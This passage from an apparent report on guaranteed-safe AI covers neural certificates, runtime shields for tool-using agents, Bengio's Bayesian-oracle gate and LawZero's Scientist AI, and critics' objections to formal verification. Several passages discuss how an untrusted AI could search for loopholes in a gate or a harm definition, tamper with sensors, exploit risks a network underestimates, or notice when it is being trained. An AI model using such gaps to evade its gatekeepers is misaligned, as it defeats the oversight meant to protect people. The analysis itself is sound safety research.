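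In the simplest case, a part has a set of safe states, and a proof must show two things. If the part is in a safe state and its inputs meet the assumption, its next state is also safe. Whenever the part is in a safe state, its outputs satisfy the promise. To combine the parts, an engineer only has to show that the promises imply the assumptions along every connection. For example, if an upstream tank never releases more than 2 units of water a minute, and the certificate for the tank below it assumes an inflow of at most 3, the engineer can conclude that the pair is safe without analysing the two tanks together.

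The reasoning works even when two parts feed each other, though it looks circular because each part's safety depends on the other's guarantee. A part's outputs depend only on its present state, so if both parts are safe now, both guarantees hold now. Each part therefore receives acceptable inputs and is safe at the next step, and the same argument applies to every step after that.

Checking a system in parts can greatly reduce the number of boxes. Twelve variables with 100 divisions each give 10²⁴ boxes, while four parts with three variables each give 4 million. The true figure is higher because the checker for each part must also cover every input that part may receive from its neighbours. With one input per part, the total is 400 million, which is still manageable.

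Capucci and Myers extended this scheme to Lyapunov functions for parts that receive disturbances from their neighbours. They also proved that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed model if the simplified model represents it correctly, a feature ARIA had asked for in its modelling language. They left practical implementations to future work, so they did not measure how much time composition saves or test whether engineers can find suitable assumptions.

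Finding suitable assumptions may be the hard part. An assumption that is too strict will fail because the neighbouring part can't satisfy it. If it is too loose, the part that relies on it can't be certified. Composition also helps much less when every part depends closely on every other, because each part then has many inputs.

Other researchers are working on particular kinds of network. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers connected systems that respond after a delay. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses a finite amount of data instead of explicit equations for each part. It requires the parts to be monotone, which roughly means that raising one variable never lowers another, so the behaviour at the extremes limits everything in between. This is a strong requirement, but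 the method is one of the few proposals here that make both the world model and the proof easier to obtain.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Training a certificate separately takes extra work. Reinforcement learning usually produces something similar alongside the policy, called a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that the value function contains a valid certificate if the reward is chosen correctly.

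Suppose the system earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal that it never leaves, and each step of delay reduces the value of future points by 10%. The value at the goal is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One step away it is 9, and two steps away it is 8.1. Subtracting each value from 10 gives scores of 0, 1 and 1.9, which fall as the system approaches the goal, as a certificate for reaching the goal requires. The theorems cover a much wider range of properties, such as repeatedly visiting two places while never entering a third, and allow for random movement.

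The experiment used a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent moved in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, the researchers tested one policy that satisfied it and one that didn't. All eight good policies produced valid certificates and all eight bad ones failed the check, matching the results from PRISM, an independent program.

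This confirms the theorems on a problem that existing tools could already solve. The researchers computed the value functions exactly. A larger problem would need a neural network to approximate them, which they left for later work. An approximate value function may violate the certificate's conditions in places, so a sound checker would still have to examine it, with all the drawbacks described above. The method also certifies only properties that hold with probability 1, so it can't yet express a probability limit such as 1 in 10,000, the kind of specification Dalrymple had in mind.

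### An AI agent that uses tools

A language model that works with files, email and web pages lacks the small, obvious state of a pendulum or a maze, because its next action may depend on everything in its growing transcript. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of safety-relevant facts. For an agent that manages files, the list might include whether a backup exists. The method then certifies which actions are safe in each combination of facts, and a supervisory layer called a shield restricts the agent to those actions.

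The certificate doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. A file system responds to a delete command the same way no matter who sends it, so one certificate covers any language model, including one that is trying to cause harm. The design also needs a safe way to stop, in case no other action is acceptable. It is closer to the 2024 proposal than any of the controllers above because it has a model of what actions do, a specification, a proof and a gate.

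It relies on the strong assumption that, given the listed facts and the chosen action, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next. For example, if the list omits the path of the file to be deleted, the certificate is the same whether the file is temporary or the only copy of someone's records. A shorter list makes the proof easier but such mistakes more likely. Someone still has to decide which facts matter, and for an agent with access to the open internet, it is hard to see how they could be confident that the list is complete.

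*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build such models themselves. As an agent learned a predictive model of its surroundings, it would also build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier could analyse, and measure the error between the two. This would address the part of the problem that certificates leave open, but it is a research vision, not a working system.

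### How much of this came from the framework

Most research on certificates for neural controllers arose independently of the guaranteed-safe AI framework. A British aerospace project supported the 2020 work on Lyapunov networks, which appeared four years before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The reach-avoid certificates date from 2022, and European Research Council grants supported the nine-rooms work in 2023. These researchers wanted to make learned controllers safe enough for cars and aircraft, a goal that predates the framework and does not depend on it.

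ARIA's theory grants to Abate and Giacobbe supported research that was already well under way. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), Abate described it as an ongoing programme with the same two steps as in 2020: training a neural certificate on samples, then using a solver to check that it holds everywhere. The grants are better evidence that this research was useful to the framework than that the framework changed it.

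The evidence that the programme influenced Capucci and Myers is stronger. Both acknowledge ARIA grants for their paper, and they thank Giacobbe and one of his co-authors on the value-function paper for discussions, so category theorists and verification researchers were talking to each other as ARIA had hoped. The paper builds on Capucci and Myers's earlier theory of how systems fit together, so ARIA probably directed existing expertise towards safety certificates.

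Citations are a poor measure of uptake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites Dalrymple and his co-authors in a section on guaranteed safety by design, and recommends research on verifiable world models and on building systems from verified components. This puts the framework on an international agenda but doesn't implement any of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also cites the 2024 paper, but it studies the models that capable agents form internally, while the framework's world models are separate from the agent. Neither work joins a world model, a specification and a verifier in a working system. These are only two of the papers that cite the framework, so they don't show how many others have built such a system.

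On this report's scale of uptake, the researchers who certify neural controllers count as building verifiers, because the models in their experiments are mostly standard test problems. None of the controllers described above ran real equipment behind a gate that blocked uncertified actions.

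## Bengio's probabilistic version and LawZero

The certificates for pendulums and drones all rely on a model that engineers wrote down beforehand. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, works on a version of GS AI for settings too complicated to model this way. An AI learns many possible models from data and estimates how likely each one is, and a gate blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high. This could cover far more than systems with a dozen variables, but much of the safety then depends on the quality of the estimates.

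In his 2024 seminar talk, Bengio started from a Bayesian oracle, an AI trained only to estimate the probability of an answer given a question and the available data. The oracle gives every theory of the world a weight, its posterior probability, which is proportional to the theory's initial plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted the data. According to the notice from Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, Bengio asked what could still go wrong if these weights were perfect. One danger he named was that the true theory might predict harm but be outweighed by theories that don't.

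Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare estimating harm to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the one who is right. If it always uses the highest estimate, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may never approve anything. The paper looks for a rule between the two that still comes with a guarantee.

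### Three theories about a drain

The earlier water tank example shows how such a rule works. An AI proposes to open the inlet fully for an hour, and the operators will accept at most a 5% chance of overflow. Three theories about the drain fit the measurements so far.

| Theory | Weight given the data | Chance of overflow if true |
|---|---|---|
| The drain is clear | 70% | 0.1% |
| The drain is partly blocked | 25% | 1% |
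| The drain is about to jam | 5% | 40% |

The average is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.3%. A gate that used the average would let the AI open the inlet.

The paper's simpler cautious rule multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.02, so the rule selects the jamming-drain theory. The gate then uses that theory's full 40% chance of harm as its estimate and blocks the action.

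Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the estimate from this rule is never below the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory starts on the list with a weight above zero, and that the observations are independent samples from one fixed source. It doesn't establish how much data is enough. The independence assumption rarely holds for an AI that acts, because its choices affect what it sees next.

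Their other rule drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.04, the jamming theory stays because its 5% of the total weight exceeds the 4% threshold, and the gate refuses. With α = 0.1, the theory drops out, the estimate falls to 1%, and the gate approves. That estimate is lower than the plain average, so a badly chosen α can make the "cautious" rule less cautious than averaging.

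The guarantee for this rule is that if

α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any data)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at or above the true risk at every step and for every action. The proof uses the same tool as the tank's certificate. One divided by the true theory's weight is a supermartingale, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory therefore probably keeps enough weight to stay on the list.

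If the three drain theories started out equally likely, the guarantee at α = 0.04 holds with about 88% probability. Raising that to 99% would require an α below 1/300. An AI choosing among a huge number of theories might start with only a one-in-a-million weight on the true one, and a 99% guarantee would then require an α below one in a hundred million. With α that low, almost any theory that predicts harm can block an action unless the data have firmly ruled it out.

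More data can make the rule less restrictive. Suppose the operators wait and get readings that have a 90% chance of appearing if the drain is clear or partly blocked, but only a 10% chance if it is about to jam. The jamming theory's weight falls to 0.6%, and both cautious rules (with α still at 0.04) now allow the action, with an estimate of 1%. If the drain really was about to jam, such readings would still appear 10% of the time, and the gate would then allow an action with a 40% chance of flooding the room. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability because such mistakes can happen.

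Data from working sensors cannot distinguish a theory of when harm occurs from a theory of when the sensors record harm, because both make the same predictions. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list, so the gate can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors if tampering is harm under the true theory.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten more yes-or-no values determines how much each feature adds to the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. The agent starts out treating them as equally likely and learns from the rewards, which include random noise. Any single reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The researchers included the explosion to imitate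 cases where something the user wants more of, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

They compared the two cautious rules with a gate that used the average and with one that "cheated" by knowing the true theory. Under a strict limit on risk, the agent never died with the average-based gate and almost never with the cheating gate. Under looser limits, the agent often died with the average-based gate and generally earned less than with the cheating gate. When α was near 1, the α rule rejected few actions and the agent often died. When α was near 0, the rule rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as the average-based gate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler cautious rule, used outside the conditions its proof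 requires, was about as restrictive as the α rule at its strictest.

These results give a developer little reason to prefer the cautious rule, at least in this game. The proven guarantee also covers only a small part of the range of α. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the guarantee gives no assurance once α exceeds about 0.001. When α was large, the estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, large values of α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

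Even perfect knowledge didn't protect the agent when the limit was a 10% risk of death per action, because the risks accumulate over an episode, as they did over the nine rooms. If every action carried exactly that risk, the agent would die in about 93% of full-length episodes.

The game includes all three parts of the GS AI design and a gate that blocks actions, but its world is a textbook problem. By this report's measure, the researchers built a verifier, which they also describe as their focus.

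### When a neural network supplies the weights

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every weight directly. A realistic system would have far too many theories for that, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the weights and help search for a cautious theory. Their proofs assume exact weights, so the bound would not apply if the network got them wrong. For example, if it gave the jamming drain 0.1% instead of 5%, both cautious rules would approve the action.

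An agent that tries many proposals until one passes the gate will tend to find the actions whose risk the network underestimates, so the errors may not be random either. The paper lists this as an open problem, along with how to correct conservatively for the network's errors, limit overcaution, work with partial theories, and turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability.

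### From the oracle to Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which develops the oracle into a design for a general-purpose system. The system would understand the world as a scientist does but have no goals of its own. On 3 June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

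The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. By contrast, developers train a chatbot first to estimate the probability of which words come next, and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero blames these two stages for AI systems that imitate human drives or flatter their users.

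LawZero wants to remove the imitation by rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualization. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed code go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. If someone writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data records that the page contains this claim, which is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it.

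A second network, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that bear on a question. In the tank example, these would be the three theories about the drain. The Predictor gives the probability of each theory and the chance of overflow under it. The average chance of overflow, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 2.3%. If the Predictor gave 10% for overflow directly, training would penalise the difference between the two estimates. The explanation also provides a record that people can read.

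LawZero requires that the Predictor's training not depend on the effects of its answers, a property it calls consequence-invariance. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, and nobody may select one version over another because its answers led to better results. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, as it can other facts about the world.

The Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, determines which answers to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm. The Scaffold compares the 30% with the risk of serious harm from withholding the answer. If that risk were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the Scaffold would withhold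 it.

This guardrail estimates risk using the Predictor's overall probability, which averages over the possible explanations. In the tank example, that probability is 2.3%, low enough for the inlet to open. Developers can compensate for this averaging by setting a strict threshold, but the design no longer includes the 2024 rule that prevented a majority of theories from outweighing one that predicted danger.

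### A theorem about training

LawZero published its main safety argument in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with a system that never answers. They proved that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

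R is defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands based on how far their answers are from the ideal ones. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

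The proof takes only a few lines. The difficulty lies in the two numbers, which the researchers write cannot be computed directly in practice. They argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10^(−20,000).

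They acknowledge that independence is only a rough assumption and that the theorem doesn't need it, but the tiny figure depends on it completely. A network uses the same weights for every answer, so a single fault, such as a blind spot for one style of manipulation, could produce thousands of matching mistakes. The share of dangerous Predictors might still be small, but it could be many orders of magnitude larger than that figure.

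The researchers argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training doesn't reward causing harm, so only accidental correlations could push it towards the dangerous Predictors. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of C. They suggest training many Predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

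The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian weights, which depend on the available data. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

The researchers must also assume that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would stay safe over a whole deployment. Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this, because small risks can build up, as they did in the exploding game. If each released answer raised the odds of harm by 1% and the increases multiplied, a thousand answers would raise the odds about 20,000-fold.

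LawZero said in its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that under clearly stated conditions the chance of producing a dangerous system is "extremely small". One condition is that R and C are small enough, which nobody has yet shown for any real Predictor.

### What is left of the 2024 design

| Part of the 2024 design | Bayesian oracle (2024) | Scientist AI (2026) |
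|---|---|---|
| World model | Weighted theories learned from data | A network's probabilities, with explanations in words |
| Safety specification | A yes-or-no harm and a limit on its probability | A harm described in ordinary language and a limit on the added risk |
| Verifier | An upper bound on risk, proven if the weights are exact | The network's own estimate of the risk |
| Gatekeeper | Refuses the action | Withholds the answer |

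The verifier has changed most. Nobody can check a network's estimate that an action has a 1% chance of causing harm the way they can check the tank's certificate. The Predictor supplies both the model and the judgement, so an error in one is likely to affect the other.

The 2026 theorem concerns the chance that a training process goes wrong, expressed in terms of two unknown numbers. Separately, the researchers argue that the Predictor's answers approach the ideal ones as data and computing power grow. Neither proves anything about a particular Scientist AI that someone might deploy. The 2024 framework accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, so Scientist AI still belongs to the family, but its guarantees are much less rigorous than those for the tank or the certified pendulum.

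### Objections and LawZero's replies

LawZero's researchers raise several objections to their own approach, including that a system trained to predict well might learn to make its predictions come true. They compare this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. They reply that the Predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, so it gets no credit for changing the future. This works for a single training run if the developers keep to that fixed set. Later runs may include what happened after deployment as ordinary data, and developers would have to resist keeping whichever version had performed best in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal requirement is hard to test from outside and may need relaxing.

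The Predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of getting such knowledge out "eliciting latent knowledge". LawZero requires the Explainer to put its reasons into words. These reasons feed into the final probability, so a false rationale would create inconsistencies that the training penalises. LawZero's researchers concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in language. For the cases this misses, they argue that hidden beliefs could lead to serious harm only if the Predictor made the rare, coordinated mistakes that the theorem covers.

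It is also unclear whether a network can learn what "X is true" means in subjects such as politics, where nearly all the data are records of people's claims. LawZero plans to include the truth of each claim among the possible explanations for why somebody made it, so that the Predictor is trained on questions about truth throughout. The researchers say that whether this is enough is an empirical question.

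The hardest objection concerns the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that an AI couldn't get around if it tried would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They reply that theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the Predictor has no reason to look for loopholes. That seems right for a system that only answers questions. But LawZero also wants Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for AI agents, and an agent searching for permitted ways to reach its goal may well find the gaps in the definition.

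### Money, staff and results

LawZero grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio founded. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Gates Foundation was also a supporter by January 2026, when Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio had become much more optimistic about a technical solution. The July 2026 paper lists LawZero as an affiliation for ten of its sixteen authors.

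LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components of Scientist AI. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. If LawZero receives the full amount, it will have more than twice the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

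LawZero doesn't yet appear to have a trained Scientist AI. Its research page listed none in late November 2026. The page is incomplete, since it leaves out the July paper, but no test of a trained Scientist AI has turned up elsewhere either. The one experiment on the page used existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. This raises the possibility that a model could notice when it is being trained, which supports the case against relying on tests, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

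*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) is more relevant. It examines whether current frontier models already give matching answers when they estimate a probability directly and when they average over possible explanations. None of these models had the training that LawZero proposes, so this paper doesn't test Scientist AI either.

Important parts of the design are also unfinished. The July paper sets requirements for contextualization but provides no complete algorithm for it. At the launch, Bengio said LawZero would use open-source AI models to train its system. The 2026 design instead trains the Predictor from scratch, which is likely to cost much more than starting from an existing language model. The researchers suggest that retraining an existing model by their method, which would be much cheaper, could provide early evidence about its safety and accuracy.

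By the measure used here, LawZero has proposed a whole system and proved a theorem about part of it, but has not publicly combined the parts. Bengio has said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. At LawZero's launch, he planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models.

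## The dispute over verifying systems that act in the open world

Bengio turned to learned estimates because nobody can write down complete rules for most of the places where a capable AI would act. Two critics think the same difficulty undermines much of the rest of GS AI. Andrew Dickson published a list of five limitations in August 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro and Goldhaber replied in comment threads on the forum LessWrong.

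Both critics value formal verification as engineers use it today. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests programs on automatically generated inputs. He worked at Anthropic but stressed that his views were his own. In the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post *Provably Safe AI*, he wrote that he had turned down an offer to co-write the 2024 paper. He supported the research as part of a varied portfolio but found the paper uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods.

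Some of the criticism was aimed at an earlier, bolder proposal. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that building powerful AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees control over it. Dickson believed that GS AI researchers in general wanted failure rates of zero. One reader objected that the 2024 framework requires only a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that only near-certainty is of much interest when an adversary is looking for weaknesses, because nobody would accept a DNA synthesiser that makes a bioweapon 1% of the time. He is right about 1%, but a limit of one in a million would be well worth having even though it isn't zero. The important question is whether anyone can justify such a small figure.

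### Proofs concern symbols

The first limitation Dickson described is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while an AI acts on physical objects. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. Their guarantee didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson cited figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

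He also claimed that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a guarantee of the kind GS AI researchers want. One reader countered with ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, which researchers formally verified in 2015. But their proof covered only part of the problem, and they assumed that aircraft follow the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults. The result is a useful guarantee about a real machine, but it falls far short of proving that two planes won't collide.

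Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers' models of beams and circuits rest on those laws through layers of approximation. Another commenter doubted that the layers connect so neatly, because engineers choose different approximations for each problem and correct them with measurements. Someone who knew only quantum theory and had never seen water freeze couldn't predict in detail how it freezes.

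The Rowhammer attack, an example Omohundro himself described under *Provably Safe AI*, shows how a layer can fail. A proof about software normally assumes that a memory chip keeps what a program stores in it, but a Rowhammer attacker accesses some rows of memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Omohundro would add the chip's electromagnetic behaviour to the model. That might well stop Rowhammer, but engineers know to add this layer only because somebody found the attack.

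His best example was bridges, which Ammann also used. Engineers keep about five million bridges standing by following good design rules. People could write these rules in Lean, and anyone could then check a certificate that a design obeys them. The reply was that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that met every rule and still collapsed.

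This matters for GS AI because an untrusted AI would be searching for loopholes. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said the proof would have to cover every action available to a specified class of attacker. So bridges are good evidence that people can guarantee safety against wind and traffic, but much weaker evidence that they can guarantee it against such an AI.

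### What a wrong model costs

The water tank shows how quickly a guarantee can lose its value. The engineer proved that the risk of overflow from level 1 is at most 1 in 512, assuming that the level rises with probability 1/3 or less each minute. Suppose the valve sticks, as in the original example, and the level rises half the time. From level x, the average danger score a minute later is

(1/2) · 2^(x − 9) + (1/2) · 2^(x − 11) = 1.25 · 2^(x − 10)

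The score now grows by a quarter each minute on average, so the certificate fails. The 10% risk given earlier follows from the average level, which stays at 1 because the level is as likely to rise as to fall. Every tank ends up either empty or at 10, so if p is the share that overflow, 10p = 1 and p is 10%.

Smaller errors matter too.

| Real chance of rising each minute | Risk of overflow from level 1 |
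|---|---|
| 33.3%, as in the model | 0.10% |
| 35% | 0.18% |
| 40% | 0.9% |
| 45% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 10% |

At 35%, the tank still meets its limit of 1 in 500, although the old certificate no longer proves it. At 40%, the model is off by less than seven percentage points, but an overflow is nine times as likely as the engineer's model implies.

A general rule follows. Let ε be the proven limit on the risk, assuming the model is right, and let δ be the probability that the model is wrong. Then

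P(harm) = P(harm and model right) + P(harm and model wrong) ≤ ε + δ

The proof limits the first term to ε. The second term can't exceed δ, the probability that the model is wrong, because it only counts harm that occurs when the model is wrong. If the proven risk is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the total risk is at most 1.0001%. Lowering the proven risk to one in a billion would make almost no difference, as the bound on total risk would still be about 1%.

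The engineer can do better if she knows how the model might fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the valve is stuck, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then at most 0.99 × 0.195% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.29%. This is above the 0.2% limit, so the gatekeeper should refuse. With the sharper certificate, which gives the exact risk, the total is 0.197% and the tank just passes. But this works only if nothing besides a stuck valve could go wrong, because the only safe assumption about an error nobody has thought of is that it is certain to cause harm.

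Dalrymple and his co-authors looked beyond testing because it takes too many trials to show by tests alone that an AI system fails less than once in a million cases. Showing the same about a world model takes just as many. GS AI has one advantage, which is that many engineers can use and test the same model of steel or water for decades, while each new AI system starts with no record. But a mistake in a shared model affects everything that relies on it.

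Omohundro recognised that δ needs a value. He wanted provable estimates of how likely a proof's assumptions are to be true, but he didn't think the philosophical groundwork for such estimates existed yet.

A more conservative model can make δ smaller. The tank's backup controller shuts the inlet when the level nears the top, and its guarantee assumes only that the level rises by at most one unit a minute and that the inlet closes on command. The guarantee therefore holds whether the level rises a third of the time or always. The drawback is that the operators must leave part of the tank unused, and the guarantee still fails if the inlet jams open.

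Monitoring also helps, if there is enough time. A monitor that counted how often the level rises would need about 100 readings to tell a chance of 1/3 from a chance of 1/2, with an error rate of roughly 4% either way. Tanks with the stuck valve that do overflow take 33 minutes on average, so many would overflow before the monitor had enough readings. A monitor for a power grid might be much faster, but one that detected a released pathogen would detect a harm that nobody could undo.

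### Biology, society and other people's computers

The second limitation Dickson described is that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. He argued that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

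Hatfield-Dodds also used the example of DNA synthesis. He understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists still can't explain what much of the genetic material in our own bodies does.

Omohundro answered that he meant something much simpler. A synthesis machine would make only sequences that carry a cryptographic signature from an approved body, such as a safety committee. If its hardware detected tampering, it would erase the machine's secret keys. The specification is then that the machine makes nothing unsigned, and proving this requires no biology. This is a good partial answer because it could stop an AI from ordering smallpox in secret, but the committee must still judge the biology and might sign a dangerous sequence without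 recognising it.

The signature scheme doesn't make the broader proposal workable. Dickson quoted the 2024 paper's call for proof that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a conservative limit. Nobody can prove that without knowing what the sequence does. A verifier could refuse every unfamiliar sequence, but that would block a lot of legitimate research. Hatfield-Dodds asked readers of *Provably Safe AI* to write a world model and specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for research on spreading engineered genes through wild populations.

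Society is even harder to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Omohundro proposed starting with social rules that people can state exactly, such as voting procedures, and didn't claim that formal methods could soon solve the harder problems. One commenter asked how proofs about voting procedures could be an alternative to pausing AI development, since they would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro said the proofs were a first stage on which more ambitious guarantees could build.

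Another commenter, who strongly favoured software with built-in proofs, saw a similar difficulty even when everything happens inside computers. Programmers can prove that a program does what they want, but it is far harder to prove that it will never harm somebody else's machine. For example, a series of ordinary requests could trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server. The proof would have to cover every way the rest of the internet might go wrong. Containment avoids this by restricting what the program may do, but a program that can't affect anything outside itself isn't much use.

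Hatfield-Dodds concluded that the three-part design shifts the problem to the world model without solving it, because he would still need convincing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. World modelling and threat modelling overlap more than he allows, because a world model is partly a threat model in a form that a computer can check. Building one is worth the extra effort when people understand the threats but there are too many situations to check by hand, as with a grid controller. It helps much less when the main uncertainty is what the threats are.

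### Measuring the starting point

Dickson's third limitation is that even with perfect rules, no one can predict what a system will do without knowing its present state. He complained that the 2024 paper gave this only a footnote. As an example of the difficulty, he pointed to a Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would still contain errors.

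Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring without friction has a constant total energy E, so if the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. An engineer who knows an upper limit on the starting energy can therefore calculate a permanent limit on the weight's movement without knowing where it started. The tank's certificate works in much the same way, since its conditions hold at every level.

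This answers the objection for systems with a suitable quantity to track. A critic doubted that anyone would find one for a brain or a large neural network, and Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail. He would instead limit what such a system can do. That works for a machine with a fixed set of actions but doesn't help with the people the machine affects.

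### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson's fifth limitation concerns whether a proof applies to a particular machine. The 2024 authors hoped that anyone would be able to check such proofs with minimal trust. Dickson asked how the owner of a synthesis machine would know that it matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. The user of an online chatbot can't even inspect the computer running it. He thought a guarantee would need continuous physical inspection, with access to hardware and source code that frontier developers were unlikely to grant. The guarantee also lapses when the machine or its surroundings change, so somebody has to keep checking that the assumptions still hold.

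Omohundro responded by proposing more verified technology. Tamper-detecting hardware and trustworthy records would show where each component came from and who had maintained it. He had in mind disasters such as the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which a container ship hit after losing power. One commenter doubted that a proof would have helped. A circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures, and a model built from basic physics would be far too large to compute, so someone has to choose a level of detail in between and might omit the fault that matters. Managers may also cut corners, builders may make mistakes and crews may ignore the manual.

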